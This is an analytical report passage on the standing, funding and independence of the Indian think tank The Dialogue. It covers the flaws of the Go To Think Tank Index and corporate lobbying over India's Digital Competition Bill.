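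The Pioneer's *AI summit showcases inclusive vision* (2026) reports more than 3,250 speakers and 500 sessions in the New Delhi programme. A technology policy think tank in the same city could easily have taken part in an event that large, but it is unconfirmed whether The Dialogue or CoRE-AI did. Even if they did, appearing in one of so many sessions would be weak evidence that they influenced what governments agreed there.

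## The Dialogue's standing, funding and independence among Indian technology policy organisations

The Dialogue's best-known outside credential is a University of Pennsylvania ranking that, according to the description of its column at SCC Online, placed it among the world's "Top 10 think-tanks to watch out for" in 2021.

### The Global Go To Think Tank Index

The ranking is the Global Go To Think Tank Index, which James McGann, a lecturer in international studies, compiled every year with the help of student interns. McGann's *2020 Global Go To Think Tank Index Report* (2021) came out on 28 January 2021, which explains the year in The Dialogue's claim. Its list of 109 "Think Tanks to Watch in 2020" has "Dialogue (India)" at number 9.

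The entry gives no city or website, but it very probably refers to The Dialogue, since both the country and the rank fit. ThePrint's *More visible & vocal*, an article on the growth of Indian think tanks, calls the organisation "Dialogue India" and gives the same rank. The entry is not the Inter-American Dialogue, which the 2020 index lists separately under its full name. That Washington institute also calls itself The Dialogue and publicised its place in the 2018 index in *Dialogue Ranked Among Top 25 Think Tanks in the USA*.

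The claim is therefore accurate but easy to misread. "To watch" is one of the index's special categories, and McGann defined it by excellent research and innovative advances in the previous 24 months. A place on that list does not mean that The Dialogue was one of the ten best think tanks in the world. Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, came 82nd on the same list but second in the world for its use of the media. The Dialogue was not on the index's list of 54 AI policy think tanks.

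McGann's programme compiled the index in three rounds. In September and October 2020 it asked more than 8,100 think tanks and about 12,800 journalists, donors and policymakers for nominations. An organisation needed ten nominations to reach the ballot, unless it had been among the top-ranked in 2019. In a survey from 15 October to 15 November, people then ranked the nominees by picking names from alphabetical menus. Finally, expert panels received information packets by email and made the selections in November and December.

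The programme invited 44,992 people to take part, and 3,974 of them, about 9%, answered at least some of the survey's 60 questions. The survey took 16.3 minutes on average, or about 16 seconds per question. Many people skipped questions and so had longer for the rest, but nobody could compare the research of dozens of think tanks in that time. Most respondents must have chosen names they already knew.

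McGann acknowledged that the programme had no budget, staff or field research, and that a place in the index was not an endorsement. He encouraged respondents to consider many criteria, including how diverse a think tank's funding was and whether it disclosed conflicts of interest. But the list of think tanks to watch has no scores or reasons, so readers cannot tell whether anyone applied these criteria to The Dialogue.

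The 2020 edition also contains plain mistakes. It lists the Council on Energy, Environment and Water, a Delhi institute founded in 2010, among the best think tanks founded in the previous two years. Google DeepMind appears twice on the AI list, at numbers 18 and 32.

Critics had complained about such problems for a decade. Seiler and Wohlrabe (2010), in *A critique of the "Global Go-To Think Tank" rankings for 2009*, found the method deficient and the results considerably inaccurate. On Think Tanks, an organisation that studies and supports think tanks, objected that an earlier edition counted TED, the conference company, as a think tank and gave no reasons for its choices. TED was still in the index in 2020. On Think Tanks also told funders to be wary of grantees that cite the ranking as proof of their worth, and argued in another article that the index confuses visibility with influence.

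That last criticism also limits what the ranking can show. The Dialogue was just over three years old when the survey opened. Unless it had carried over from the 2019 rankings, at least ten people or organisations had nominated it, and the panels then kept it near the top. This is reasonable evidence that people in the field had heard of it, an achievement for a young organisation, but not that its research was good or that ministries used it. Sanjay Kumar of the Centre for the Study of Developing Societies, a research institute in Delhi, told ThePrint that Indian think tanks in general have "more visibility than influence on policymaking".

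The Dialogue cannot update its placing, because the 2020 edition of the index was the last. McGann died on 29 November 2021. In TTCSP's *Obituary — Dr. James G. McGann*, the programme's board promised to continue his work, but the programme closed. When SAS repeated The Dialogue's claim in September 2024, the opinions behind it were almost four years old and dated from well before CoRE-AI existed.

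### Other Indian technology policy organisations

Comparing The Dialogue with similar organisations is more useful than ranking it. India had 612 think tanks in 2020 by McGann's count, more than any country except the United States and China. ThePrint reports a trend towards specialised think tanks, as government becomes more complex and officials look for outside expertise. Many organisations work on technology policy, and they try to influence the government in quite different ways.

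The Internet Freedom Foundation campaigns for digital rights. It grew out of the public campaign for net neutrality in the mid-2010s, backs court cases and depends on donations from its supporters. It can openly criticise a ministry or a company because it does not need either as a partner.

The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy works much more closely with the government. Its lawyers help ministries draft laws, and its founder, Arghya Sengupta, sat on the Srikrishna committee on data protection. This gives it direct influence, though advising ministries may make it harder to criticise them.

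Carnegie India, the Delhi centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, does research and holds large events, including the annual Global Technology Summit, where ministers speak. Its director, Rudra Chaudhuri, told ThePrint that the centre now focused on technology, data protection and security.

The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) is larger and broader than The Dialogue. ORF's *Annual Report 2024* (2024) lists a Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology alongside programmes on economics, diplomacy and India's neighbours. ORF and India's foreign ministry host the Raisina Dialogue, a yearly conference unconnected with The Dialogue. ORF raised about ₹30 crore (roughly $4 million) in 2019–20, which made it the best-funded think tank in India, according to ThePrint.

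The Centre for Communication Governance is part of National Law University Delhi, so its researchers can take on questions that no ministry has raised yet. The Esya Centre, also a New Delhi think tank specialising in technology policy, is the closest in type to The Dialogue.

The Dialogue stands out among Indian technology policy organisations for hosting CoRE-AI, which has large corporate members. This makes its work more like that of a trade association such as NASSCOM than is usual for a research institute, and makes its independence a more pressing question. It has no university backing, no known drafting role in government and a much narrower range than ORF.

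### Three parts of independence

A think tank's independence depends on who pays for its research, who chooses the questions and who approves the findings. It can be independent in one of these respects but not another. For example, a company might pay for a study and never see a draft, but still have chosen a subject on which it expected a helpful answer.

Funding is easier to check than standing or independence. In his report, McGann calls a think tank "autonomous and independent" if it has significant independence from any one donor or interest group and its operations and funding are autonomous from government. He calls it "quasi-independent" if it is free of the government but controlled by a donor, client or interest group that provides most of its money and has significant influence over its work. By this standard, getting 60% of its funding from one company is a greater concern than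 getting 6% from each of ten.

The Dialogue's funders and their shares of its funding are unconfirmed, so it is impossible to say which description fits. One clue to its income is a job advertisement, reposted by the legal training company LawSikho, that lists "Consultancy" among The Dialogue's four activities, with research, discourse and outreach. Consultancy usually means paid work for a client, who sets the question and often owns the answer. The advertisement doesn't name any clients, and the word may also cover unpaid advice to officials. But if The Dialogue advises companies for a fee, readers of its research would want to know which ones.

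Several other Indian think tanks publish information about their funding. The Centre for Policy Research's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) includes a balance sheet and sections on grants and funded research projects. Carnegie India publishes a list of its corporate supporters. The Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru names its donors, including the Infosys Foundation, on its website. PRS Legislative Research states that it began with a grant from the Ford Foundation and later received money from Google.org, Google's charitable arm.

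Funders can also disclose grants themselves, which lets readers see who paid for a think tank's work and how much. The MacArthur Foundation's *Observer Research Foundation* page lists a two-year grant of $500,000 to ORF in 2024 and another of $50,000 in 2026, partly for a policy brief on AI and inclusion.

Published accounts can show how much money a think tank received without showing who gave it. ThePrint found that the 2018–19 audited accounts of the Vivekananda International Foundation, a Delhi think tank with close ties to the government, described most of its income simply as "donations".

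A funder's influence on which questions a think tank studies is harder to see from outside. Yamini Aiyar, then head of the Centre for Policy Research, complained to ThePrint of the "projecticisation of funding", meaning that donors prefer to fund particular causes and projects rather than support an institution. Nitin Pai, a co-founder of Takshashila, said that several small think tanks either close or compromise by taking up popular causes. General funding lets a think tank study whatever it thinks is important, while one that depends on project grants must study what somebody will pay for, even if every finding is honest.

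During the pandemic, a working group organised by McGann's programme recommended that think tanks treat businesses as partners in research projects and not only as donors. This might give researchers access to data and engineers, but it also gives companies a say in what to study. Shamika Ravi, an economist at Brookings, instead told ThePrint that good research needs a firewall between an institution and its funders, and that government money should stay below 7–10% of total funding. She wanted the same distance from private funders.

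Approval of findings is the least public of the three because it depends on contracts and on who sees drafts. There is no evidence that a sponsor has changed a report by The Dialogue, but its review process has not been publicly described in a way that would rule this out.

The Dialogue's published positions are only indirect evidence of how independent it is. Its stands on messaging apps, content delivery networks and encryption all suited large internet companies, though campaigners or independent specialists shared some of them. The text of a submission rarely shows whether a think tank agrees with a company because both are right, because it generally distrusts regulation, or because the company pays it.

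A better test would be an issue on which the interests of large platforms clearly conflict with those of their users or smaller rivals.

### Technology companies and the Digital Competition Bill

India had such a dispute in 2024, over the draft Digital Competition Bill. Indian competition law mostly punishes companies after they have abused a dominant position. The bill would have added *ex ante* rules, which set out in advance what the largest platforms may not do. It was modelled on the European Union's Digital Markets Act.

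SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational companies, describes the campaign against the bill in *Big Tech Lobbying in India*. It reports that Google, Meta and Uber all opposed the bill on the grounds that it would harm innovation. The Internet and Mobile Association of India, whose members include these companies, warned that the bill could "dry up venture investments in tech start-ups". American business groups made similar arguments.

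SOMO says technology companies also financed consultancies and think tanks to shape the public debate. A researcher who had worked on the bill described well-produced events and studies which claimed the bill would raise prices or hold back innovation. The researcher called this "a loop", because the companies could then cite the events and studies in their own lobbying as if they were outside opinion.

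The loop would work without any dishonest research. A company only has to find people who already distrust *ex ante* rules and fund them to publish more. Each researcher may be sincere, but officials will see many more studies on one side and may mistake this for expert consensus. A strict rule against sponsors editing drafts would not prevent this, because the danger comes from who pays and who chooses the questions.

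SOMO gives little evidence for this part of its argument. It does not name the researcher, and it offers two examples. In April 2024 the technology policy publication MediaNama held a discussion of the bill with funding from companies including Meta and Google, which also took part. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research centre, warned India against copying the European law, and SOMO says that the centre's comments did not disclose funding from Amazon and Meta. MediaNama is a news outlet and the centre is foreign, so SOMO does not identify any Indian think tank that took money to oppose the bill, and it does not name The Dialogue.

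It is unclear how much the think tanks contributed to the outcome. The government withdrew the bill in August 2025 and promised a market study before refining the draft. SOMO attributes the withdrawal to the concerns of American technology companies and large Indian ones, and also describes trade pressure. Trade associations had reportedly asked the Trump administration to treat the proposal as a barrier to American business. With a tariff dispute under way, the government might have dropped the bill even without the think tanks' work.

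SOMO's account still matters for The Dialogue because Google, one of the companies SOMO criticises, belongs to CoRE-AI. Google's membership makes it reasonable to ask whether the company funds The Dialogue or directs its research, though it does not prove either. Any comments The Dialogue made on the bill would be worth comparing with Google's.

### The case for bringing companies in

The Dialogue is open about working with companies. Its job advertisement for a programme manager says the role is to "engage with key stakeholders, including government, academia, and private sector", and describes the organisation's aim as a "development-oriented narrative that demonstrates the impact of policies on people". Rizvi also argued for CoRE-AI as a way to bring separate groups together.

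A good practical argument for this approach is that companies know things officials need, such as how many people use a service, what a new duty would cost and whether a technical requirement is possible. Harsh Pant of ORF told ThePrint that India has a "large state capacity deficit", which leaves plenty of room for ideas from outside. A ministry that refused to hear from companies would write worse rules. And if companies must lobby, it is better that they do so in front of academics and critics who can answer them than in a private meeting.

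Roundtables have to include the critics, though. Indian app developers who pay fees to Google's app store had good reasons to want the Digital Competition Bill, and a roundtable on it without them would have misled the officials who attended. The host decides whom to invite, so the case for holding roundtables depends heavily on the host's fairness.

There is also a financial argument for accepting corporate money, since Indian think tanks have few sources of funding. On Think Tanks' *Funding challenges and future prospects for Indian think tanks* reports a survey in which most depended on domestic funding and 36% expected an unfavourable year ahead. Foreign money requires a government licence, and the Centre for Policy Research lost its licence in January 2024. Pai told ThePrint that Indian philanthropists still prefer social work and activism, where results are easier to see. A technology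 policy think tank that refused all corporate money might not survive, and public debate would then lose an organisation able to read draft rules closely.

Neither argument justifies secrecy. Manjeet Kripalani, who runs the Mumbai think tank Gateway House, told ThePrint that the organisation wanted Indian companies to invest in research because they had thought only of lobbying. Company-funded research looks much like lobbying to outsiders unless the think tank names the sponsor.

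A simple remedy would be to disclose in each report who paid for it, who proposed the subject and whether the sponsor saw a draft. Transparify, which On Think Tanks recommends as an alternative to the Pennsylvania ranking, rates think tanks on how openly they disclose their funding, and anyone can repeat its checks. ThePrint's article ends with a one-sentence disclosure that Nandan Nilekani, whom it mentions as a backer of Indian research institutions, is also an investor in ThePrint, so readers can decide how much the connection matters.
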